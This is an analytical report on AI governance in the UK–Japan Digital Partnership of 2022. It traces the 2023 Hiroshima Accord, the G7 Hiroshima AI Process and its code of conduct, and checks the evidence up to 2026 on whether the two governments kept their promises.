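# AI governance in the UK–Japan Digital Partnership of December 2022: what was promised and what followed

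## What the two governments promised on AI in December 2022

One British ministry and three Japanese ones launched the UK–Japan Digital Partnership, a non-binding framework for cooperation on digital policy, on 7 December 2022. It covers telecoms, semiconductors, cybersecurity, data, online safety, digital markets and digital government. About 130 words of its ten pages concern artificial intelligence. They deal with AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, principles and institutions through which governments and others try to steer how people build and use AI. The partnership predates the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the two prime ministers' Hiroshima Accord and the national AI safety institutes, which all date from 2023 or later.

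### Who signed, and what they built on

The British signatory was the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which handed its digital work to a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023. Japan had three signatories: the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which coordinated the Japanese side; the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry; and the Digital Agency, which works on modernising government services. The full text, MIC's *Japan-UK Digital Partnership*, has signature blocks for four senior ministers, including Michelle Donelan for Britain and Kono Taro for the Digital Agency, but their deputies signed it. MIC's *Launch of Japan-UK Digital Partnership* (2022) lists two Japanese state ministers and a vice-minister as attending in person, and Paul Scully, a junior minister at DCMS, as joining online.

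The ministries named three foundations for the Partnership, and AI governance is nearly absent from all of them. The first, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *UK-Japan Joint Statement* (2019), covers AI as a research subject. In it, the two governments encouraged the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to work with three Japanese research bodies, and they hoped to use robots and AI in assisted living. The second, the Comprehensive Economic Partnership Agreement of 2020, is a trade treaty. The UK government says it prevents the forced transfer of algorithms and expands future cooperation on emerging technologies, which is relevant to AI firms but hardly a policy on AI. The third is a joint commitment of 4 May 2022 to deepen digital collaboration, which the UK government (2022) published as a short news story. It created a yearly meeting of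 senior officials, the Digital Group, and does not mention AI.

AI was not a main topic when the UK–Japan Digital Group first met, on 6 October 2022. *Results of the First UK-Japan Digital Group Meeting* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the main topics as work in multilateral meetings, data, telecoms suppliers, cybersecurity and semiconductors. Two months later, the Digital Partnership included a section on AI. Industry may have influenced this. That October, in JEITA's *Strengthening the UK-Japan Strategic Partnership Through Innovation* (2022), the trade associations techUK and JEITA had asked for cooperation on AI through bilateral dialogue, international forums and standards bodies. The AI section uses much the same channels, though anyone drafting it would probably have listed them. techUK's response to the partnership, *UK and Japan launch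 new a digital partnership*, welcomed the inclusion of its suggestions on data flows, cybersecurity, common standards, telecoms and chips, but did not single out AI. The UK government's press release, *New plans to strengthen tech ties between UK and Japan*, does not mention AI.

Both governments were already making similar agreements. The same three Japanese ministries had started a partnership with the European Union seven months earlier, also with a yearly ministerial council (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Launch of Japan-EU Digital Partnership*, 2022). UKTN (2022) reported that Britain was on a "streak" of digital partnerships as it tried to fill the gap left by Brexit. Britain and Japan would therefore probably have formed some sort of partnership even if it had not covered AI.

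### Legal standing and machinery

Under paragraphs 4 and 5, the Partnership creates no legally binding obligations, alters no existing agreement between the UK and Japan, and "will not be deemed as an international agreement".

The vocabulary fits. Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, set out the wording that keeps a document from reading as a treaty. Hill is a treaty lawyer and a consultant to Britain's Foreign Office, and the advice is to write "participants" for "parties", "will" for "shall" and "decide" for "agree". The four ministries are accordingly "Participants" who "have decided" to set up a partnership and "will" do various things under it. In the UK government's *UK-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023), a binding text, "the Parties hereby agree". So a phrase such as "will ensure" in the AI section expresses an intention and imposes no duty.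 (The British government's web page still calls the document the "Digital Partnership Agreement", a word that Hill advises officials to keep out of titles.)

The choice of form also affects parliamentary scrutiny in the UK. Before ratifying a treaty, the British government must normally lay the text before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days. According to the UK Parliament's guide, *Treaty*, ministers need not notify Parliament of non-binding instruments, and the House of Commons has no established route for debating them.

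The Partnership has no legal force and works through meetings. Ministers meet once a year as the Digital Council, which sets the scope and objectives. Director-generals, the senior officials just below the top of a ministry, meet once a year as the Digital Group. The UK government's *UK-Japan Digital Partnership* page describes this level as a steering board that monitors progress and makes recommendations to the ministers. The two sides also agreed to consult industry, academia and civil society, and to review the scope as circumstances change. The paragraphs on these arrangements don't require anyone to publish a progress report or put AI on an agenda. The Partnership allows for "suitable arrangements" on individual topics but does not name a working group on AI.

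### The three general aims

The AI section opens with three broad sentences. In the first, the ministries promise to "work closely to support trustworthy, human-centric and responsible development and application of AI". Ministers from the Global Partnership on AI had used similar language in a declaration in Tokyo two weeks earlier, endorsing human-centred values and, in very nearly these words, the "trustworthy, responsible and sustainable use of AI" (GPAI 2022). The aim is so broad that it is hard to think of anything either government could do that would count as failing to support it.

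The second aim has the strongest verb in the section. The ministries "will ensure" that their shared commitment to democracy and human rights informs the principles and frameworks for governing AI. They do not specify whose frameworks they mean. Each government could argue that it was already doing this for its own frameworks, but two countries cannot ensure it for the world's.

The third aim is to "continue to coordinate" in international forums to prevent a fragmented global market, ensure interoperability and promote responsible AI. In a fragmented market, every country has its own incompatible rules, so a company must restart its compliance work for each one. Interoperability would let the company reuse much of that work, even though the rules are not identical. For example, a company that had tested a recruitment tool for bias and written up the results for a British regulator could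 reuse most of that file in Japan, even if Japanese law differed on who must submit it and when. Interoperability requires much less than harmonisation, in which countries adopt the same rules. In *EU-Japan Digital Partnership*, a study of the sister agreement, Csernatoni and Pejsova (2025) thought full harmonisation might be unrealistic there too, and recommended convergence on principles and standards.

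The British and Japanese ministries did not define interoperability. Elsewhere in the document, they also use the term for telecoms equipment, the internet and digital identity, where engineers can check whether two systems work together. No such check existed for AI rules in 2022, and the ministries did not propose one.

### The four actions

Under the aims come four actions, each with its own verb. The ministries promised to *deepen* collaboration in international forums, "notably" three of them.

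- The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is an international initiative that brings governments and outside experts together on responsible AI. Canada and France led its creation, and it started work in June 2020 with Britain and Japan among the founders. By 2025 it had become an integrated partnership of OECD members and GPAI countries, as GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025) describes it.
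- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a club of mostly rich democracies that compares its members' policies and drafts common standards for them.
- The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Britain is a member and Japan an observer. In 2022 it was starting work on a treaty on AI, which the Digital Council would take up by name in January 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcomes of the Third Ministerial Council of the Japan-UK Digital Partnership* (2025).

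The text gives no baseline for this collaboration, so nobody could easily show that either government had failed to "deepen" it. Only something drastic, such as leaving GPAI, would clearly break the promise. *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that Japan took the chair for a year from November 2022, so Japan was about to become more active there in any case. Greater Japanese activity in GPAI during 2023 is therefore poor evidence that the Partnership worked.

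The ministries also promised to exchange information on progress in carrying out the OECD's and the G20's AI principles. The OECD's ministerial council adopted its principles first, on 22–23 May 2019, in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which sets out five values-based principles and five recommendations to governments. The principles cover shared growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The OECD's *AI principles* page calls them the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They are not legally binding, but a government that adheres to them makes a political commitment. The G20, the group of large economies that includes China, Russia and India, took up the same principles, as the law firm Cuatrecasas noted in *OECD updates AI principles* (2024), so the two sets are nearly identical.

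This is the easiest of the four actions to check because it has a definite subject, which is how officials in each country were carrying out the principles. But a single conversation between them would be enough to keep the promise, and nobody has to publish a record of it, so an outsider could not tell whether the promise had been kept.

On technical standards, the ministries agreed only to *explore* opportunities for collaboration, "including through initiatives such as the UK AI Standards Hub". A technical standard is an agreed written specification, for instance of how to measure a system's accuracy or manage its risks. The Hub helps companies, regulators and researchers understand, use and develop such standards through a searchable database, training materials and events. AIhub's *Launch of the AI Standards Hub* (2022) dates its opening to 12 October, eight weeks before the partnership,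 and lists the Alan Turing Institute as its lead, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory as partners, and DCMS among its supporters. The Hub's purpose was partly national. When the UK government announced the pilot in *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, it spoke of increasing Britain's contribution to global AI standards. The Hub is the only initiative named in the AI section, which mentions no Japanese counterpart, and a signatory was already backing it for its own reasons.

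The promise to explore was nearly impossible to break, because officials could have kept it by meeting once and concluding that there was nothing to do together. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, overstated the promise when it logged the Partnership as including "commitments to cooperate in setting standards" for AI.

Finally, the ministries promised to share information that would improve AI policies and to "facilitate coordination among like-minded international partners". In diplomacy, "like-minded" refers to governments with similar values, in practice mostly democracies. This promise overlaps with the work in GPAI and the OECD, and occasional emails between officials would be enough to fulfil the part about sharing information. An outsider could hardly show that either government had broken any of the four promises unless there were a public break, such as a walkout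 from GPAI.

### What the section left out

The AI section has no deadline, budget or measure of success. It comes under the Partnership's first pillar, "Digital Infrastructure & Technologies", beside telecoms, cyber resilience and semiconductors. The third pillar, "Digital Regulation & Standards", covers online safety, digital markets, technical standards and internet governance. AI comes up there only through a second mention of the Standards Hub, as a way to link British and Japanese industry. This placement is limited evidence of how the governments saw AI, since the section itself is about principles and governance. AI's absence from a list near the start of the document is more telling. The list gives the needs on which the ministries are "specifically aligned", from telecoms supply chains and free data flows to harmful online content and chips.

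Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code on request, is also missing. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, a week before the launch, and it reached 100 million users in under three months, according to the Gulf Times. Four ministries could not have reworked an agreed text in seven days, so the omission is weak evidence about their judgement. The text also leaves out safety testing, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities or failures. It covers safety only through the 2019 version of the OECD principles, which the OECD revised in 2024 to deal more directly with safety and other problems that generative AI had raised.

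In the same document, the ministries were more specific about telecoms, where they already had a project in mind. They state that mergers and other pressures have left too few suppliers of network equipment, then list eight actions. None has a date or a sum of money, and several are worded as weakly as those in the AI section. For instance, the ministries promised only to "explore" cooperation between testing laboratories. But they also undertook to develop joint research on named technologies, such as Open RAN, a design for mobile networks that lets operators combine equipment from different makers. A working group on supplier diversity had existed since March 2022, and in October the Digital Group had discussed concrete approaches to the research. After two years one could check whether a joint research project existed, but the AI section contains no commitment that could be checked in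 this way.

### The case for a loose agreement

The partnership's vague text had advantages. The two governments agreed it quickly, signing seven months after their joint commitment of May 2022, with no ratification to wait for. It is also easy to revise. The ministries provided for "iterative refinement and expansion" as technology, geopolitics and their own preferences changed, which was sensible for AI. A detailed, binding AI chapter from December 2022 would have locked in priorities from the months before ChatGPT, and the two governments might have spent 2023 renegotiating it. The yearly meetings also give officials a counterpart to call and a date by which they need something to report, though this benefit barely shows in public documents.

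The EU–Japan partnership is also non-binding and has drawn more comment, so it offers some evidence on whether non-binding partnerships work. EIAS, a Brussels think tank on Asia, called the non-binding clause the partnership's main weakness and feared that the goals would end up "at the bottom of a bureaucrat's shelf". EPRD (2024), reporting on a workshop for the partnership's stakeholders, called it "a flexible cooperation instrument for concrete deliverables". Later events support the second view, at least for semiconductors. Csernatoni and Pejsova list a memorandum on semiconductors in July 2023, a research workshop in January 2024 and an arrangement for exchanging information on subsidies in May 2024, but they add that many other elements were still exploratory or preparatory.

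On AI, too, the EU and Japan were more specific without a treaty. In a 2023 statement, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published, they said they intended to open a permanent channel for updating each other on their AI rules and to hold exchanges on generative AI. They had the advantage of writing after ChatGPT, but the comparison still suggests that the British–Japanese section was thin more because of its timing, and the lack of a joint AI project in 2022, than because of its legal form. London and Tokyo evidently did not think the form was the problem, since they used it again for the Frontier Technology Partnership of June 2026, which techUK, in *The UK and Japan launch a Frontier Technology Partnership*, described as a political statement of intent.

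## The 2023 leaders' texts: the Hiroshima Accord and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

Two agreements with similar names came out of Hiroshima in May 2023, within days of each other. The Hiroshima Accord, between Britain and Japan, covers their whole relationship, from fighter aircraft to offshore wind, and only a small part of it concerns AI. The Hiroshima AI Process deals only with AI and belongs to the G7, a group of seven large democracies (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States) whose meetings the European Union also attends.

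### The Accord's two AI clauses

Prime ministers Rishi Sunak and Kishida Fumio issued the Accord in Hiroshima on 18 May 2023, the day before the G7 summit opened there. The UK government (2023), in *The Hiroshima Accord*, describes it as a set of new agreements on defence, trade and investment, science and technology, and global issues such as climate change. The full text from the UK and Japanese governments lists its promises in 29 bullet points, two of which mention AI.

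In the Hiroshima Accord, the prime ministers undertook to "continue to accelerate and deepen bilateral collaboration" across all areas of the Digital Partnership, and gave AI, telecoms suppliers and cross-border data flows as examples. The text of the 2022 Partnership that MIC published already included "accelerate and deepen" among its core aims, so the prime ministers were mostly endorsing what four ministries had said they would do. AI had become slightly more prominent, however. It was absent from the ministries' list of shared needs but came first among the prime ministers' examples.

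The other clause covers only AI. The prime ministers promised to "promote further discussions" on it, with a focus on human-centric and trustworthy AI, interoperability between AI governance frameworks, and governance grounded in shared values. They also promised to work closely on "generative AI and foundation models". Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI models that developers train on very broad data and then adapt, or let others adapt, to many tasks.

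| | Digital Partnership, December 2022 | Hiroshima Accord, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | Four ministries | Two prime ministers |
| Interoperability | Coordinate in international forums to "ensure" it | Hold discussions "promoting" it |
| Shared values | "Will ensure" that they shape AI principles and frameworks | Discuss AI governance grounded in them |
| Generative AI | No mention | Named, along with foundation models |
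| Forums and projects named for AI | GPAI, OECD, Council of Europe, UK AI Standards Hub | None |
| Deadline or deliverable on AI | None | None |

The promise gained more senior backers and covered a wider subject, but became less firm. Officials can cite a prime minister's backing when they ask for staff or a meeting with a minister. But the promise was to promote discussions, and nobody could check in 2024 whether the two countries had done enough to keep it.

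The prime ministers were more specific elsewhere in the Accord. They set an end-of-year deadline for a memorandum on critical minerals and a partnership on clean-energy supply chains, and they created a Cyber Partnership. The UK government's press release, *PM to agree historic UK-Japan Accord ahead of G7*, is about defence, semiconductors, cybersecurity and renewable energy, and mentions neither AI nor the Digital Partnership. AI was evidently not what the government wanted to publicise. The G7 was due to take up AI the next day, which was a decent reason not to fix a separate bilateral programme.

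In the Accord's introduction, the prime ministers also spoke of maintaining "strategic advantage" in emerging technologies such as AI and quantum computing. This language was more competitive than anything the ministries had put in the AI section of the 2022 Digital Partnership.

Much of the Accord's language on AI governance seems to come from the G7. On 30 April, eighteen days before the Accord, the G7's digital ministers committed themselves to "human-centric and trustworthy AI" and stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" in a declaration that MIC published. The Accord repeats both phrases word for word. This is unsurprising, since British and Japanese officials had worked on both documents, but it is an early hint that more ideas were passing from the G7 to the bilateral relationship than the other way.

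### How the G7 built the Process

The April declaration also started the Process. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and its three digital ministers chaired a meeting in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the ministers wanted faster discussions on how to use and govern AI responsibly, as applications such as ChatGPT were "taking the world by storm". In the declaration, they planned further G7 talks on generative AI, which could cover governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

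The G7 ministers accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members" and looked for ways to make different systems work together rather than write a single rulebook. The *G7 Action Plan for Promoting Global Interoperability between Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2023), an annex to the declaration, is modest. In it, the ministers resolved to raise awareness of international technical standards, help more organisations take part in writing them, and try to hold a workshop or roundtable on topics such as risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes.

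At the Hiroshima summit of 19–21 May, the G7 leaders turned this plan for talks into an instruction. In their communiqué, they told ministers to establish "the Hiroshima AI process" through a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI, and to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year. The passage closely follows the Takasaki declaration, including in the topics it lists.

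The OECD did some of the preparatory work. Its *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* used a questionnaire to G7 members to take stock of the technology's opportunities and risks and to find common priorities. The digital ministers met online on 7 September and endorsed a summary of the results for the leaders, according to their statement, which MIC also published. By then the subject had widened from generative AI to "advanced" AI systems, with generative AI and foundation models as the main concern.

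The principal documents came out on 30 October. In the *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), the leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and called on those organisations to commit to the code. They also told ministers to complete a broader policy framework and a work plan by the end of the year, and to consult governments, companies, academics and civil society outside the G7.

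Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024) report in *Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the ministers endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December, a month before the deadline. The paper calls it the first policy package of its kind that the G7's leaders had agreed. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists its four parts: an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, guiding principles for "all AI actors", the code of conduct for developers, and joint projects to develop tools and good practice. The principles now applied to organisations that deploy or use advanced AI as well as those that build it.

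The seven governments and the EU went from first plan to finished framework in seven months. That was fast, probably in large part because the whole package was voluntary.

### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations working on the most advanced systems. It lists eleven actions, which developers should follow with a risk-based approach, putting the most effort where the potential harm is greatest.

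One action is to identify and reduce risks, including through independent external testing, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted. A developer might, for example, let outside specialists try to get instructions for a weapon out of a new model, and fix the weaknesses they find before release. Other actions, which the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* groups by subject, concern risk-management policies, incident reporting and information sharing. A developer whose model had helped someone commit a serious fraud, for example, would tell others what had happened so they could check their own systems for the same flaw.

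The code is far more concrete than anything in the Partnership's AI section, but it is guidance for companies. Britain and Japan took on almost no duties under it beyond encouraging developers to adopt it. They could reasonably count it towards their 2022 promise to coordinate in international forums, but it did not commit either government to change a law or recognise the other's rules.

### Members and company reports

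After its year as G7 chair, Japan began recruiting other countries. On a visit to the OECD in Paris in May 2024, Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the spirit of the Process. Newsday reported that about 49 countries and regions had joined. By October 2025 the group included 57 countries, among them Britain, and the EU, according to MIC's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). The latest published figures, in MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), are 66 members in March 2026 and 38 companies and other organisations in an associated "Partners' Community".

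Joining the group requires little of a country, so the number of members mostly reflects Japan's diplomatic efforts. Only 34 members, including Japan, sent anyone to the group's meeting in Tokyo that March. Nine countries, not including Britain, took part at ministerial level.

In 2023 nobody was checking whether developers followed the code. During Italy's G7 presidency in 2024, the members asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). Companies tested a draft reporting framework, the G7 settled the final version in December, and the framework opened on the OECD's website on 7 February 2025, according to MIC's *News & Updates*. Organisations answer structured questions about each of the code's eleven actions, and the OECD publishes the answers.

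By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Eleven of the organisations are from Japan, 10 from France and nine from the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each reported more than once, as has Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The Paris transport operator RATP has also reported.

The OECD lists no organisation as British. That looks bad for a country that presents itself as a leader in AI governance, although ownership may partly explain it, because Google DeepMind, the best-known AI developer in Britain, belongs to an American company.

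In May 2026 the OECD published a second version of the framework that is simpler for small firms and has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. By mid-November some of them, including France's Mistral AI, had not published a report.

The reports are a fair test of how far the Process has advanced interoperability, which both the Partnership and the Accord promised to support. The framework gives companies a common vocabulary, and they can save some work by reusing their answers when regulators in different countries ask similar questions. But the OECD does not review or verify what companies submit, and it warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". No British or Japanese regulator has to accept a report in place of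 its own paperwork, and the framework does not let companies meet one country's rules by showing that they have met another's.

### Did the Partnership influence the Process?

There is a reasonable case that the Partnership contributed to the G7's work on AI in 2023. The four ministers had listed "Japan's G7 Presidency in 2023" in the Partnership as a forum for joint work, and the UK government (2022) repeated the point in its launch press release. The three ministers named in the Japanese signature blocks, Matsumoto Takeaki, Nishimura Yasutoshi and Kono Taro, also chaired the Takasaki meeting. The two governments put the Hiroshima AI Process first among their results on AI in their January 2024 report on the Partnership's progress, published on the UK government's website.

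Each of these points is weaker than it first appears. The reference to Japan's presidency is about digital technology in general. The ministries mentioned the presidency again under semiconductors, as an occasion for work on supply chains, but did not include the G7 among the forums they named for AI. The three Japanese ministers would have chaired the Takasaki meeting even without a partnership with Britain. In the progress report, the two governments wrote that G7 leaders had established the Process and that they themselves had cooperated with "like-minded partners". They listed the Process as something they had both taken part in, but did not say that the Partnership had brought it about.

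The Process also has an obvious explanation that does not involve the Partnership. The G7 had been discussing AI principles since 2016, when Japan last held the presidency. ChatGPT then made generative AI an urgent issue for governments, and Japan was hosting the summit and free to set its agenda. Arab News (2023) reported that Hideki Murai, Japan's deputy chief cabinet secretary, called the October documents a "great achievement" for Japan as chair. All the members had to agree to the texts, so Britain would have had a say in them even without the Partnership.

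Japan's own account supports the same conclusion. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Diplomacy* traces the Process to the leaders' direction at Hiroshima and does not mention the Partnership. It lists AI initiatives with India, France and the countries of South-East Asia and Central Asia, but mentions Britain only as a host of AI summits. The foreign ministry did not sign the Digital Partnership and may have overlooked another department's project, so the omission should not carry too much weight.

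The evidence suggests that the G7 would have launched much the same Process, with much the same code, even if Britain and Japan had never signed anything in 2022. It is plausible that the Partnership made it easier for officials in the two capitals to compare positions before G7 meetings, but no public document confirms this. The G7's influence on UK–Japan cooperation is easier to see, since the G7 supplied the wording of the Accord's AI clause and the leading item in the Partnership's first report on AI.

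The public documents also don't reveal a distinct British contribution to the Process. G7 texts are issued on behalf of all the members, so they would rarely show who had proposed what, and Britain may have contributed a good deal to the drafting without any record of it. MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023) reports that Matsumoto held a series of bilateral talks there, but names only Ukraine. Britain's visible work that autumn took place alongside the Process. It hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park two days after the code came out, and its National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines on secure AI, which the two governments later described as "supplementary" to the G7's work.

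Britain's part has stayed small since then. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted an action plan in Tokyo that names a lead for each activity, none of them British. The plan lists the Foreign Office once, as co-host, with Japan's foreign ministry and the OECD, of a workshop in South-East Asia that Thailand is organising. The Partnership had envisaged this kind of joint work in the Indo-Pacific, though the plan does not connect the two. MIC, Fayston Preparatory School and Singapore's media and technology regulator will lead a study of interoperability between the Process and national frameworks, a subject on which London and Tokyo had twice promised to work together.

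## What the official record shows was done, 2024 to 2026

Ministers from the two countries reviewed the Digital Partnership at Digital Council meetings on 16 January 2024 and 22 January 2025, and issued a joint text after each. These texts are the closest there is to an official account of what became of the 2022 promises on AI. The ministries were reporting on their own work, so their praise for it is weak evidence. Their omissions are more useful, because they had good reason to mention any success.

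### What the ministers reported

The January 2024 progress report, which the UK government published, makes four points about AI, mostly about work with other countries. The first concerns the Hiroshima AI Process. In the second, the ministers welcomed the results of Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They then promised to work together so that developers build security into AI models from the start and maintain it throughout a system's use. Finally, they agreed to promote the Hiroshima AI Process abroad and to encourage companies to commit to its code of conduct. None of the four points describes AI work that British and Japanese officials had already done together without other countries.

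In their January 2025 joint statement, published on the UK government's website, the ministries wrote that the UK and Japanese AI safety institutes had built a "strong and enduring relationship". The Japanese institute was then eleven months old. Both institutes had taken part in a joint testing exercise before the international network of AI safety institutes held its launch event in November 2024. The ministries also cited their support for the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and the Council of Europe's AI convention, and wrote that exchanges on AI rules would continue to drive interoperability "where appropriate".

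The ministries' plans for the following year were vaguer. They promised twice to "continue to scope opportunities", once for work on testing and international norms and once for joint research and shared computing infrastructure. Officials usually use this phrase when they do not yet have a project. On semiconductors, the same statement records a joint call for research proposals, an industry roundtable in March 2024 and a trip for small British firms to a Tokyo trade show.

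In its summary of the meeting, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gave examples of the progress the ministers had reaffirmed: 6G research, chip supply chains, data flows, and the online marketplace and cloud services that governments use to buy and run software. AI appears only further down, among the key points of the joint statement, which suggests that the ministers were prouder of other work.

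### The four actions, checked

| Action promised in 2022 | Evidence up to 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deepen collaboration in GPAI, the OECD and the Council of Europe | GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work; both countries signed the Council of Europe's AI convention | Both took part, with no sign that the Partnership made a difference |
| Exchange information on carrying out the OECD and G20 AI principles | Neither Digital Council text mentions the principles; the 2025 text mentions undated "policy exchanges" | Probably kept, but an outsider cannot check |
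| Explore collaboration on technical standards | Neither text mentions the AI Standards Hub; Japan's institute held talks that covered it | Kept, in the weak sense of "explore" |
| Share information and help like-minded countries coordinate | Contact between the safety institutes; a joint testing exercise; the Friends Group | Kept, mainly through larger groups of countries |

**International bodies.** Two of the three forums that the ministries named in 2022 have since combined their work on AI. GPAI's members and the OECD agreed in New Delhi in July 2024 to form a single partnership under the GPAI name. Britain and Japan belonged to both organisations and were among the dozens of countries that supported the change. Neither Digital Council text mentions GPAI, which is a little surprising because it was the first forum on the 2022 list and Japan had chaired it for most of 2023.

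The Council of Europe's convention matters more because it is a binding treaty. It requires countries that join to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its rules apply directly to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but each country has more freedom in how it deals with the rest of the private sector. Britain signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature. Japan signed on 11 February 2025, three weeks after the ministries had listed the convention among their joint commitments.

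The convention's obligations apply to a signatory only after it ratifies. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force, and it had not entered into force when Japan signed. The two prime ministers did not mention the convention, or any plan to ratify it, in the Frontier Technology Partnership of June 2026. Both countries already had places at the Council of Europe, so they would have taken part in the negotiations without the Digital Partnership.

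On the day Japan signed the convention, it also joined about 60 countries in endorsing the Paris AI summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which Britain and the United States did not endorse. A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Britain objected that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute later that week, so its concern about security was probably sincere.

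Britain's refusal to sign the declaration counts only slightly against the promise to "continue to coordinate". Two governments can consult each other closely and still disagree, and their officials may have done so before Paris. The declaration also set no rules for companies, so the refusal did not fragment the market, which was the danger the ministries had wanted to prevent. But the ministers had noted in January 2024 that France would host a summit, and they met again less than three weeks before it, yet any attempt they made to reach a common position failed.

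**Principles and policy exchange.** The only likely evidence of exchanges on the OECD's and G20's principles is the 2025 sentence about "bilateral policy exchanges on AI rules and regulation", which gives no date, participants or findings. The same statement gives dates for a telecoms dialogue (19 November 2024), a cyber dialogue (September) and an exchange on online safety (October), so the lack of such detail for AI suggests that the exchanges were informal or few. It would be surprising if there had been none, given how often the same officials met at the G7 and the OECD.

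**Standards.** The ministers discussed technical standards at both Councils, but mostly for telecoms. In 2025 they also planned to discuss standards for "critical and emerging technologies", which would presumably include AI. The AI Standards Hub, the only initiative the ministries named in the 2022 AI section, does not appear in either text.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) provides better evidence. The institute (J-AISI) was studying conformity assessment for AI, meaning ways to check that a product or organisation meets a standard. In the year to March 2026, its staff held talks in Britain, Germany and France with several organisations, including Microsoft, the French and German standards and accreditation bodies, and the Alan Turing Institute, which leads the Hub. They discussed joint certification, a draft international standard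 on assessing AI systems, and the Hub's activities, including an event it held in March. Staff also met Britain's representatives on the international committee that writes AI standards.

These talks are enough to fulfil a promise to explore, but it is harder to credit the Partnership with them, because a Japanese team working on AI certification would have had good reason to visit London without it. J-AISI does not mention the Partnership in connection with the talks, describes the study's aim as finding a "winning scenario for Japan", and consulted German and French organisations on the same subjects.

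The fourth promise, to share information, has the best evidence that it was kept, because of the safety institutes. Neither institute existed in 2022, and the ministries could not have planned for them. The joint testing exercise also involved other countries, so it was at least as much coordination among like-minded partners as UK–Japan cooperation.

### The study of data flows

The most specific promise on AI in either text was in the section on data. In January 2024 the ministries announced a joint study of how AI depends on data that crosses borders. The study would cover every stage of an AI system's life in particular sectors. Japan's Digital Agency and Britain's DSIT would gather evidence on what happens when governments restrict such transfers, for instance by requiring companies to keep data inside the country. Under such a rule, a London company that wanted to train a medical tool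 on Japanese hospital scans might have to move its computing to Japan or do without the scans.

The 2022 AI section contained no project like this one, which had a subject, two named departments and a starting date, "as early as possible in 2024". The UK government calls it "a bilateral project under the Digital Partnership", so, unlike in other cases, there is little doubt that the Partnership led to it.

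The ministers' statement a year later, in 2025, did not mention the study. Its data section covers government access to data, privacy rules and a review of the arrangements that let personal data move between the two countries. The statement also includes a paragraph on an experiment in which the Japanese company NTT DATA linked two data centres 89 kilometres apart, in Hertfordshire and East London. The study does not appear in the Frontier Technology Partnership either.

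The ministries never announced that they had cancelled the study. They may have finished it and kept it internal, or folded it into their work on data at the OECD. But it had more likely stalled or lapsed by January 2025, because the ministries would probably have reported a completed study as a success. That month, the industry associations techUK and JEITA were still asking for a joint workshop on data flows "to inform bi-lateral priorities".

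### A missing Council

Ministers were supposed to meet every year, so a fourth Digital Council was due around January 2026. There is no public sign that it had taken place by early December. The third was a modest online meeting, attended by two state ministers and a parliamentary vice-minister from Japan and a junior minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, from Britain.

Both governments continued to hold similar meetings with other partners. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the fourth meeting of the Japan-EU Digital Partnership Council* (2026) describes a meeting in Brussels on 5 May 2026, which two Japanese cabinet ministers co-chaired with an executive vice-president of the European Commission. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, went to Seoul in December 2025 for the second *UK-Republic of Korea Digital Partnership Forum* (2025).

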